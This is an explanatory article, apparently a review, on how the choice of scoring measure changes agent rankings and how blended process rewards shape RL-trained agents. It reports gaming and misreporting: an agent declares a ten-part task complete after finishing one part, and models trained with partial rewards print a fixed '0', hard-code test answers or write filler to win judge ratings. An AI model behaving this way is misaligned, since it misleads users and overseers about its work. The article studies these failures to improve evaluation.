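Even without partial credit, the ranking of agents can depend on how an evaluation counts repeated attempts. On multi-turn tasks, Opus leads Sol by 44.0% to 42.5% on single attempts, but Sol leads by 36.3% to 29.6% when two attempts at the same task must both succeed. Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, the most of any agent, but passed none of them all eight times. Sol passed only 14 at least once, the fewest, but it passed more tasks all eight times than any other agent. A developer who can check the results and retry might therefore prefer Grok,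 while one who runs each task unattended might prefer Sol.

### Pass marks and mean scores

*EverydayBench*, from November 2026, compares more agents and uses a different kind of score. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests on the live web, such as finding a studio to rent within a budget. Agents choose their own sources and answer. Programs first check fixed requirements, such as whether the costs add up, and a model checks whether the cited pages support the agent's claims. A model judge then uses these findings to score each part of the result from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.3 parts per task.

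The overall score is the weighted average of these marks as a percentage of 5. To pass, a result needs at least 85% overall and no mark below 3. With four equally weighted parts, marks of 5, 5, 4 and 3 only just pass, while a 4 on every part fails with 80%. A readable result scores at least 20%, because the lowest mark is 1, but a missing or unreadable result scores 0.

The main leaderboard has 19 configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort. Pass rate and mean score have a rank correlation of 0.902. The two rankings differ most for GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness, which is 17th by mean score but 8th by pass rate. GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness is 8th by mean score and 10th by pass rate.

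*EverydayBench* appears to list the rows of its pass-mark table in order of mean score, since reading them that way reproduces both the correlation and the ranks of these two configurations. If so, the two measures rank 16 of the 171 pairs of configurations in opposite order, and eight of those pairs include GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code. Without that configuration, the correlation would be about 0.97. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 take the first two places by mean score and tie for first by pass rate, each passing 42 tasks.

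GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code passed 25 tasks, while GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Codex, the configuration just above it by mean score, passed 14. GPT-6 Sol also has more runs above every pass mark from 75% to 95%, so its mean can only be lower because its weakest runs scored very badly. Zeros for unreadable output would have this effect, but *EverydayBench* doesn't break down this configuration's failures. If zeros are the cause, the two rankings differ because format failures lower the mean, while the pass rate treats them like any other failed run.

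Moving the pass mark changes the pass rates greatly and the ranking much less:

| Pass mark | Share of runs that pass | Rank correlation with the order at 85% | Rank correlation with mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.979 | 0.909 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.942 | 0.823 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.868 | 0.753 |

As the pass mark rises, the pass rate agrees less with the mean score, partly because some agents often produce good results but rarely excellent ones. At a pass mark of 75%, GPT-6 Luna in Codex passes 62.3% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passes 48.1% in the same harness. At 95%, Terra leads by 9.1% to 5.2%, but this is only seven tasks to four, so chance may explain much of the disagreement at the strict end. Two configurations pass no tasks at 95%.

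Chance also affects the ranking at 85%, because each configuration has only one run per task. A pass rate near 32% on 77 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points. The agents in 8th and 10th place are two tasks apart, which is no basis for preferring one over the other.

On a live-web benchmark, the grading date can affect scores as much as the pass mark does. When the judge regraded the same 77 runs after 30 days, the mean score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because cited pages had changed. Grading two agents a month apart could therefore change their ranking for reasons unrelated to the agents. Three Codex agents kept the same order by mean score when they were run again a month later and graded at the same time.

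### Rankings that hardly change

Some benchmarks rank models in much the same order under several measures, though the evidence for this varies in strength. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps hold one fictional user's messages, payments and travel plans. A model judge reviews the whole run, decides whether the task succeeded, and marks each item of a rubric, which has 8.4 items on average. When the models could read the structure of the screen as text, the share of runs that met every rubric item differed from the pass rate by about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

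The judge gives both verdicts in a single reply, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent verdicts would be. Both are also strict measures, so their agreement cannot show whether partial credit would change the ranking. The mean rubric scores are more useful for that because they include partial credit. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest mean score (81%) and the highest pass rate (51.9%), while Qwen3.5 had the lowest of both (29% and 10.5%). By the decomposition, Opus's unfinished runs met about 60% of their criteria and Qwen3.5's about 21%. Because Opus was ahead on both finished and unfinished runs, Qwen3.5 could not rank first under any weighting of the two.

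In *iOSWorld*, pass rate and rubric score also moved in the same direction when the action interface changed. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 purpose-built tools for each app, and its pass rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8% while its mean rubric score rose from 33% to 68%. A developer would have learned from either measure that the tools helped, but the rubric score would have made the agent look much closer to finishing its tasks than it was.

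Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested what happens when one very bad mark cancels all other credit. Three agents each answered 70 consulting tasks. Each answer went through about 15 pass-or-fail checks, and an expert gave it marks from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as the integrity of its data. The relaxed score, from 0 to 100, is

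0.5 × percentage of checks passed + 0.5 × (average mark / 3) × 100

The strict score is the same, except that a single expert mark of 0 sets the whole score to 0. This rule set the score to 0 for 10.0% of answers from OpenAI's o3, 30.0% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.4% from Claude Opus 4.6.

| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert mark, as a percentage of 3 | 63 | 56 | 52 |
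| Strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Answers of acceptable quality | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The agents rank in the same order with and without the zero rule, but o3's lead over Claude is 11 points on the expert marks and 23 on the strict score. The two leads aren't exactly comparable, because the strict score also includes the pass-or-fail checks. Asthana and colleagues tried four other weightings of checks and expert marks, which changed each agent's mean strict score by less than one point and didn't change the order.

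An answer is acceptable if it receives no zero marks, averages at least 2.5 and passes at least 80% of checks. Under this rule, o3 has 11 acceptable answers and the other agents have nine each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strict rule discards most of the information that could separate the agents, but it does not reverse their order.

Gemini ranks first if answers rejected under the zero rule are excluded. Dividing each strict score by the share of answers that remain gives their average score, which is about 75 for Gemini, 68 for o3 and 66 for Claude. Gemini also had the best answer on more tasks than either competitor. It would be the better choice for a user who could easily spot and discard the rejected answers, but o3 would be better for a user who has to rely on every answer.

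A ranking of agents that stays the same under different scoring formulas may still change under a different measure. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 analyses of industrial quality data. In some tasks, an early check shows that the agent should stop or change course, for instance because the measuring instrument is unreliable. The reward is the harmonic mean of four components: the share of required analyses performed, the share of performed analyses that were required, numerical accuracy, and the share of correct decisions about how to proceed. A penalty for misused statistics reduces the reward, and it is set to zero if the agent reads withheld data.

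Peng and colleagues recomputed the ranking under 11 other combinations of these components, including an arithmetic mean, the minimum, double weight on decisions and versions without the penalties. A ranking can stay the same under such a test and still depend on which behaviour an evaluator cares about. Each agent made the right choice in only 10 to 25% of the cases that called for stopping or changing course. GPT-5.6-luna did best on these decisions but ranked 8th by reward. Kimi-k3, third by reward, got 17% of them right.

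Changes to the task wording moved some agents even further. When Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the task to explain that a justified early stop counts as completion, Claude Fable 5.1's reward rose from 0.557 to 0.654, and it moved from 9th place to 3rd.

### When to expect a reversal

The counts of fully and partly complete runs are enough to identify which pairs of agents could swap ranks. An agent's mean partial credit lies between its success rate and its success rate plus its share of partly complete runs. If two agents' ranges don't overlap, no partial-credit scheme can reverse their order, provided the gates stay the same.

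On single-turn banking tasks, Sol's range is 110 to 129 runs, Gemini's 77 to 105, Opus's 84 to 88 and Grok's 68 to 79. Sol therefore ranks first under any partial-credit weights, and Opus always ranks above Grok. Gemini's range contains all of Opus's, so their order depends on how much credit partial runs earn. Grok could overtake Gemini only if Grok's partial runs earned nearly full credit and Gemini's earned almost none.

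Rank reversals are most likely between agents with similar success rates when one often narrowly misses and the other tends either to finish or to fail outright. High pass marks and long lists of small requirements increase the number of near-misses. A small set of tasks also causes some reversals by chance, as at the 95% mark in *EverydayBench*. Rankings are therefore least reliable in the middle of a leaderboard, where many agents have similar scores.

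The choice of measure matters little for ranking when one agent finishes many more tasks than another, or when it both finishes more tasks and earns more partial credit on the unfinished ones, as Opus did against Qwen3.5. The choice still matters for deciding whether to use an agent at all. In the same runs, Opus met 81% of the criteria on average but left nearly half of the tasks unfinished.

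## What process scores and tool-call counts say about finished tasks

Success rates and partial credit mostly measure the final result of an agent's work. Many evaluations also measure how many tools the agent called, whether the calls ran, and how closely they follow a reference solution. These process measures can help a developer find out why runs fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how many tasks an agent finishes, because an agent can score well on most of them without finishing any task.

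### Common measures and what raises them

The simplest measure is the number of tool calls per task, which an agent can raise by repeating calls. Another is the share of calls that run without an error. An agent can keep that share near 100% by making only safe calls, such as reading the same record again.

Other measures compare the run with a reference, a list of calls known to solve the task. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, use the first three of the measures below, and Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, use the other two:

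- **Exact match** requires the agent to call the same tools as the reference, with none missing and none added. The arguments can still be wrong.
- **Inclusion** is the share of the reference's tools that the agent called. An agent that called every available tool would score 100%.
- **Tool usage** checks whether the arguments match those in the reference. Perfect arguments for the early steps don't help if the last step is missing.
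- **Tool-set F1** combines inclusion with the share of the agent's tools that appear in the reference, so unrelated tools lower it.
- **Sequence similarity** takes the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both lists and divides its length by that of the longer list.

Suppose the reference for the bookkeeping job has five calls: read the ledger, read the bank's record, open an invoice, post the correction and check the balance. Agent C reads both records, opens nine invoices and checks the balance, but never posts the correction. Agent D uses a comparison tool that is not in the reference. It compares the two records, views the faulty payment, posts the correction and compares the records again.

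| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 12 | 4 |
| Share of calls that execute | 100% | 100% |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Tool-set F1 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Sequence similarity | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| **Correction posted** | **no** | **yes** |

Agent C scores at least as high as D on all six process measures, although only D corrected the books. A model judge that rates the steps might not help, because if it is asked whether each step was sensible, it could give C high marks for thorough reading. A judge asked whether the calls could solve the task is more likely to notice that C posted nothing.

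### Calls that run without finishing the task

Ouajdi and colleagues observed something similar in real agents. They tested versions of the Qwen3.5 model on 200 tasks, with tools for finance, research planning, supply chains and music. Each agent had at most eight turns per task. Three versions of the 9-billion-parameter model, all with reasoning enabled, executed more than 99.9% of their calls but differed widely in how often they gave any final answer:

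| Version | Calls per task | Tool-set F1 | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on reasoning, calls and answers | 6.68 | 0.52 | 17.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 5.52 | 0.53 | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned on calls and answers only | 4.04 | 0.57 | 86.0% |

The version that called the most tools answered least often, perhaps because it used up its turns on calls. Tool-set F1 puts the three versions in the same order as the answer rate, but F1 differs only slightly between them, while the answer rate differs fivefold. The answer rate is also a lenient measure of success, since the three versions reproduced on average only 5.9 to 8.3% of the numbers in the reference answers.

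Failed calls are not a reliable sign of failed tasks either. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 17 model configurations on 108 tasks across 32 applications, and a script checked the final state of each task. Across models, they found no significant correlation between the success rate and the frequency of errors during tool execution. They suggest that an agent can learn how a tool works from an error message. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed to matter more, and the leading models made few of them.

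Within a single model, however, runs with tool errors usually succeeded less often than runs without them. Task difficulty may explain part of this, since a hard task can cause both more errors and more failures. It can't explain the differences between models, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

The number of turns was an equally poor predictor of success. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 20.2 turns and succeeded on 38.6% of tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 26.5 turns and succeeded on 10.5%. Across all 17 configurations, the correlation between turns and success is only about 0.15. It becomes slightly negative without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 8.3 turns and succeeded on 3.7% of tasks.

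One of these runs resembles agent C's. The task was to analyse the hit songs of the 1940s, with one spreadsheet page for each year. After 66 turns, Grok Code Fast 1 had finished only 1940. It wrote that the same steps would work for the other nine years and that the task was complete.

### Calling a tool and using its result

A tool call is only useful if the agent needs it and then uses what it returns. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests these two conditions separately on 1,000 short questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers from training, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. The other 250 are controls, which the model should answer directly even though tools are available.

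A rule-based program and two model judges vote on a label for each response. On questions that need a tool, the model can skip the tool, ignore its result, add invented data to the result, or use the result without either fault. On control questions, which don't need a tool, the main error is calling one.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B called a tool on nearly the same share of the questions that needed one, about 79% and 78%. But Llama ignored the result on 30.4% of these questions and Qwen on 0.7%, so their rates of clean use were 47.3% and 77.4%. Llama also called a tool on 98.4% of the control questions, while Qwen never did. Across all 1,000 questions, Llama called a tool on about 84% and Qwen on about 59%, so a score that rewarded tool calls would wrongly rank Llama first, despite its lower rate of clean use.

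Llama-3.1-70B answered 8.9% of the control questions correctly without a tool, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, answered 98.0%, so model size alone does not explain such habits.

Even these labels depend on the grader. Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean use, 86.3% by majority vote but 80.7% by the rule-based program, which can miss a correct paraphrase. Each task is a single question, so a high rate of clean use is weak evidence that a model can finish a job with many steps.

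### Matching a reference route

In He and colleagues' experiments, following the reference and answering correctly came apart on queries that only hint at what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for hotels "with good record" instead of asking the agent to sort hotels by review score. Two models changed places:

| Model | Exact match | Judge's rating of the calls | Correct final answers |
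|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.6% | 2.34 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.5% | 1.70 | 38.0% |

GPT-5 mini must have answered at least 22.5% of the queries correctly without matching the reference, since it had that many more correct answers than matches. The judge's rating wrongly puts Gemini first, just as exact match does, although He and colleagues consider the rating a good substitute for exact match because the two are correlated.

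An agent can miss an exact match by making redundant calls. He and colleagues describe two kinds of redundant call. Some are related to the task but unhelpful, such as requesting the codes of all airports when the task requires information about Zurich's airport. Others are unrelated, such as calling a railway tool for a question about flights. Both waste time and money and can introduce errors, but the final answer may still be right. Exact match penalises an extra call as heavily as a missing one, while inclusion does not penalise extra calls.

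Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, share Anthropic's objection to prescribing an agent's tool calls. They let an agent solve a task, then turn its successful run into checkpoints that each require an effect, such as a change of state or a value returned by a tool. If several listed tools have the same effect, the agent being tested may use any of them. They tested 24 models three times on each of 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts passed.

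This design accepts more routes, but not all of them. To give every model the same data, the benchmark replays recorded tool responses, and a call without a recorded counterpart returns an error. Agent D would fail if the recorded run had never used the comparison tool that the agent uses. Human reviewers checked one model's results and disagreed with 230 of the program's 461 fail verdicts, but agreed with about 95% of its pass verdicts.

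Kamiński and colleagues also sorted the unmet checkpoints by cause. The most common cause, at 49%, was incomplete aggregation, where the agent never produced a value or piece of evidence that the task required. In 32% of cases the agent never reached a required tool, in 18% it used wrong arguments, and in 1.5% it called the right tool on the wrong server. Across the 24 models, the rate of incomplete aggregation had a correlation of −0.98 with the success rate, far stronger than that of any other signal they measured.

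Much of that correlation is built into the definitions. A run fails if it misses a checkpoint, and incomplete aggregation is the most frequent way to miss one. Some of these misses also come from the strict grader rather than the agent. The result is still useful to developers because it suggests that unfinished work is a bigger problem than confusion between similar servers, but it is not evidence that process measures in general predict success.

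The number of calls, which has no such link to the checkpoints, was a poor predictor of how many tasks the more active models solved. GPT-5.4 mini made the most calls per attempt, 5.2, and solved 25.7% of the tasks, while Gemma 4 31B made 3.7 calls per attempt and solved 42.5%.

### From opening a source to a confirmed outcome

A sequence of checkpoints can show where an agent stops making progress. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 60 days of a person's affairs, such as insurance, work and housing, in eight worlds. Each world contains 24 problems that the agent must find and resolve before a deadline. In one problem, an insurer reports a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. Six systems went through every world three times, which gives 576 problem attempts per system.

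Every attempt gets six yes-or-no scores. The first is for whether the agent opened a relevant source. The other five form a chain, each requiring the one before: the agent identified the problem, had evidence for its judgment, reached that judgment in time, took a suitable action that the other party accepted, and received confirmation that the action had worked. The table omits the evidence score, which is close to the timeliness score.

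| System | Opened a source | Identified the problem | Judged in time | Acted | Outcome confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (Codex) | 85.1% | 80.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek | 96.5% | 86.3% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Fable | 84.9% | 60.2% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini | 87.5% | 56.2% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

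DeepSeek opened a relevant source more often than any other system, but Astra resolved more problems. The two performed similarly until they had to act. In 275 attempts where both had reached a supported judgment in time, Astra acted in 268 and DeepSeek in 227. In one case, both found conflicting records about a person's weekly availability. Astra got permission and requested a correction, while DeepSeek made a note and waited for the responsible person to become available. Astra ran in a different harness from the other five systems, which may explain part of its lead.

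Gemini and Grok have similar success rates but fail at different stages. Gemini often opened a source without recognising the problem. Grok recognised slightly more problems but took no suitable action after 128 of its 289 timely judgments. A developer could not tell from the success rates alone that Gemini needs to read evidence better and Grok needs to follow through on its judgments more often.

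In the same experiment, Qwen made 12,553 tool calls and resolved 206 problems, while Fable made 8,049 calls and resolved 208. Of Qwen's 4,504 additional calls, 43.7% only reported a risk or registered something to watch.

### Did the agent reach the step being tested?

A low success rate on a memory test may have nothing to do with memory. If the agent never finds the item it is supposed to remember, the run doesn't show whether the agent would have remembered it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about long security tasks, but it applies to any test of one ability within a longer task.

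For each ability, they define a gating checkpoint, the earliest point at which the agent has what it needs to use that ability. A run that gets there has been exposed to the test. They then report the overall success rate, the share of runs that reached the checkpoint, and the success rate among those runs. When no run can succeed without passing the checkpoint,

overall success = share of runs exposed × success among exposed runs

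In one task, the agent has to find a value, complete a series of other steps and then use the value again. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 6 of 15 runs (40%) and succeeded in 5 of those 6 (83%), for an overall success rate of 33%. It never found the value in 9 of the 10 failed runs, so the low overall rate is not evidence of poor retention. Six runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds after finding the value, but in a larger study of the same model, it succeeded in 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the value. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, finding the value no longer reliably predicted success, so evaluators have to repeat this analysis for each new model.

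Shao and colleagues keep the unexposed runs, in which the agent never found the value, in the overall success rate. These runs still leave the user with an unfinished task, whichever ability the agent lacked.

Ranking agents by success after exposure is also risky, because each agent is judged on a different set of runs. In *OptionWorld*, if timely judgment is the gating checkpoint, DeepSeek resolved 62% of the problems it was exposed to, compared with 64% for Gemini and 66% for Fable and Qwen. DeepSeek drops from second place to fifth, although it resolved more problems than any of these three. One possible reason is that it also recognised harder problems, which don't count against the others because they missed them. This problem can be avoided by comparing agents only on attempts where all of them reached the checkpoint, as Zhang and colleagues do for pairs of systems.

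### Passing by a poor route

The best argument for process scores is that a successful run can still contain bad work. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,815 attempts by a coding agent, run with eight models, to fix 47 software faults. The final code passed the tests in 1,136 attempts, all of which count equally toward a success rate.

Sahoo and colleagues score an agent's process by labelling each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or organisation, and comparing the run with a branching reference merged from several other passing runs of the same task. Most of the quality score, from 0 to 100, depends on how much of the reference the run covers and whether it moves through the stages in a sensible order, without repeated failures or backtracking. Passing the tests adds 10 points.

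Passing runs with at least 70 points count as "Ideal" (20.2%), those with 47 to 70 as "Solid" (69.1%), and those below 47 as "Lucky" (10.7%). Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 lucky passes into five groups:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried similar changes until one worked | 42 |
| The fix was incomplete, but the tests had gaps | 41 |
| The agent made a small change and never checked it | 19 |
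| The agent took a different but valid approach | 15 |
| The agent explored far more than necessary | 5 |

The 41 incomplete fixes are the most serious cases for a user, because the code passed but may still be faulty. Better tests would catch them too, but a process score can show where to look. Trial and error matters more when tests are expensive or the agent's actions are hard to undo. The process score wrongly penalised the 15 valid approaches, for the same reason that reference matching penalises agent D. Merging several passing runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

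The share of passing runs that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by the average quality of their passing runs changes every model's position. GPT-4o, which passed only 34.9% of its attempts, moves from last place to third. Sahoo and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect which tasks it solved. However, the quality ranking stays the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, and GPT-4o stays third when its failed runs are included.

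Discounting the lucky passes changes the ranking by pass rate much less. Multiplying each model's pass rate by the share of its passes that were not lucky gives the share of all attempts that passed by an acceptable route. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 77.3% to 62.8% and GPT-4.1 from 59.9% to 46.0%, but only two of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, swap positions, in sixth and seventh place.

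A process score can't replace the tests. Sahoo and colleagues built a second score from similar signals, without the points for passing, and chose the weights that best separated passing runs from failing ones. It rates a random passing run above a random failing run only about 77% of the time.

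## What happens when agents are trained on a blended score

An evaluation leaves the agent as it was. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train LLM agents, the score becomes a reward that changes the agent. The model attempts the same task several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind most of the experiments below, the size of the change depends on each attempt's advantage:

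advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the reward is half outcome and half process score. A point on either half counts the same, so training tends to raise whichever half is easier to raise. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcome half is the same for all, and the process half alone determines what the model learns. Four failed attempts at the ledger task might have process scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training then moves the model towards the fourth, even if it scored highest only because it opened the most invoices. Over many updates, a small gap between process scores and task completion can become large.

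### The video-editing experiment

Zhao, Cao and Hu observed such a gap in October 2026 (*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*). They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, using 716 for training and 81, all from six films not used in training, for validation. In each task, the agent chooses the shots for a stretch of trailer, puts shots in order, trims them, or finishes the sound and transitions (a task type called Fine Cut). It has at most 100 turns and can call several tools in each turn.

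The outcome reward grades only the files that the agent delivers. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines exact comparisons with the real trailer and ratings by Gemini 3.1 Pro, in proportions that depend on the task type. A missing or malformed file gets 0. This reward gives partial credit for imperfect edits, so it is not a success rate. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash rates each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1, and the ratings are averaged. The advantage of a turn is

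A = A(outcome) + λ × A(process)

where λ is the process weight. The outcome term compares the whole attempt with the other attempts at the task and is the same for all its turns. The process term compares the turn's rating with the ratings of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. Both are in standard deviations. With λ = 0.5, a turn rated one standard deviation above average, in an attempt whose outcome is 0.4 below average, has an advantage of −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. Training therefore reinforces the turn although the attempt was worse than average. This helps if the turn really was good and does harm if the judge overrated it.

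Zhao and colleagues trained three versions for 50 updates each: one on the outcome reward alone, one with λ fixed at 0.5, and one with λ reduced to zero partway through.

| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | λ fixed at 0.5 | λ reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
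| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per run | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Runs cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With λ fixed, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The resulting agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and many of them were redundant. It hit a limit on turns or text in 44.1% of its runs. Some of those runs may already have contained a usable file, but Zhao and colleagues found that the agent often kept gathering evidence and never committed to a result. Its shot-selection score of 0.482 was well below the untrained model's and close to the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every available shot.

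The judge's instructions may explain part of this. A turn that finds new, relevant information earns +1, while a routine file operation earns 0, and valid JSON alone earns no credit. The judge penalises repetition only if the agent issues the same command and gets the same text back three turns in a row. An agent that inspects a slightly different frame each time avoids the penalty, and one more inspection can earn more than writing the answer.

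In the third version, λ stays at 0.5 until update 20, then follows the formula 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³, where u is the update number. It falls to 0.0625 by update 25 and to zero by update 30. This version had the best overall score, 0.447 against 0.413 for the outcome reward alone. It kept much of the extra inspection that the process reward had encouraged, but only 6.2% of its runs hit a limit.

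Most of the gain came from Fine Cut, which makes up about a third of the validation tasks and contributed roughly 0.030 of the 0.034 difference. Its tasks are also the longest, averaging 87 turns for the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long runs mix good and bad turns, and that an outcome reward gives them all the same credit. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% when the task was to choose shots. The fixed weight also improved on the outcome reward for Fine Cut, despite all the unfinished runs.

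The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference of 0.034 could come from chance in training, which repeated tests of the finished model cannot detect. A rise in cut-off runs from 0.3% to 44.1% is much harder to attribute to chance. The version with the reduced λ also started from the fixed version's checkpoint at update 20, so the two differ only in their training after that point. But they chose when to reduce λ after seeing the fixed version's reward curves. A developer working on another task would have to track the outcome reward separately to know when to reduce λ.

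### Rewards for wrong answers

A model can also learn to exploit a partial reward that involves no judge. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write programs in less common languages. In one experiment with Qwen 3 4B and Lua, a program earned 1 if it passed every test, 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave wrong output, and 0 otherwise.

The models learned to collect the 0.2 in partial credit. They often announced a "draft" answer and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The partial-credit part of the reward rose faster than the full-credit part.

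| Share of problems solved | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench-X |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward only | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With partial reward, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With partial reward, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

The Codeforces results are clearer evidence than the LiveCodeBench-X results. Two more runs without the partial reward, at the same settings, solved 19.9% and 21.6% of LiveCodeBench-X problems, so much of the difference on that benchmark could be ordinary variation.

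A trivial program can earn the model more reward than a serious attempt. Before training, Qwen 3 4B solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench-X problems in Lua. Suppose another 40% of its serious attempts run but give wrong output, and the rest crash. If a correct program earns 1 and a program that runs but gives wrong output earns 0.2, a serious attempt earns 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.19 on average, while a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 almost every time. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and the models hard-coded the answers to those tests. The researchers settled on a reward of 1 or 0.

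*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case in which the process rating is the whole reward. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems, and a model judge rated the reasoning in each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. After step 300 the answers became much longer, which earned higher ratings but did not make them more accurate. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average rating reached its maximum of 1.0. By then the model was producing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

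Multiplying the rating by correctness (1 or 0), so that wrong answers scored zero, prevented the collapse. But accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% from rewarding correctness alone. Tan and colleagues attribute the small gain to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, where the difference in correctness masks differences in reasoning.

The paper's own method computes two separate advantages, one from correctness across all answers and one from the ratings among correct answers only, then adds them. It reached 51.3%. It helps most when every answer in a group is correct, because the outcome reward is then the same for all of them and provides no training signal. Under the outcome reward alone, the share of answers that provided no signal grew from about 40% to 69% during training, while under the combined method it stayed near 44%. Replacing the judge's ratings with random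 ones gave worse results than the outcome reward alone, so the content of the ratings mattered.

Tan and colleagues have not tested the method on agents. The model gives a single answer to each of their problems, so it cannot use up its turns on highly rated steps the way the video-editing agent did.

### What a guarantee about the best policy covers

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, prove two properties of a score that combines success with partial credit. Their agents work in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where programs test the final state. The score of an attempt is

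S = R + c × (Φ_T − Φ₀)

R is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Φ₀ and Φ_T are the shares of checks passed at the start and the end, and c is 0.5. In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that makes two of the three changes scores 0.33, and one that makes all three scores 1.5.

The first proposition is that every success scores higher than every failure on the same task. A success has R = 1 and Φ_T = 1, so its score is 1 + c × (1 − Φ₀). A failure has R = 0, and its score is at most c × (1 − Φ₀). The difference is at least 1, whatever the value of c.

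The second proposition concerns policies, which are ways of choosing actions. If some policy always completes the task, then the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those with the highest success rate. The expected score is

success rate + c × (average final progress − Φ₀)

and neither the success rate nor the average progress can exceed 1. The expected score therefore reaches its maximum, 1 + c × (1 − Φ₀), only if the policy succeeds every time.

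This argument fails when no policy always succeeds, for example because the task depends on a service that is sometimes unavailable. No policy can then reach the maximum, and a policy can make up for a lower success rate with more partial progress. In a hypothetical task with ten checks, none of which pass at the start, a bold policy completes the task in half of its runs and passes no checks in the rest. A cautious policy completes it in 40% of its runs and passes eight checks in the rest.

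| Policy | Success rate | Average progress | Expected score at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

If these are the only options, the cautious policy has the higher score but the lower success rate. The order by score changes at c ≈ 0.26, just as a ranking of agents can change with the weights of a composite. The first proposition still holds, since each success outscores each failure, but it compares single attempts, and training depends on averages over many. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and describe it as the purpose of scoring partial completion. They also note that the second proposition does apply to their training tasks, because AppWorld is deterministic and has a reference solution for every task.

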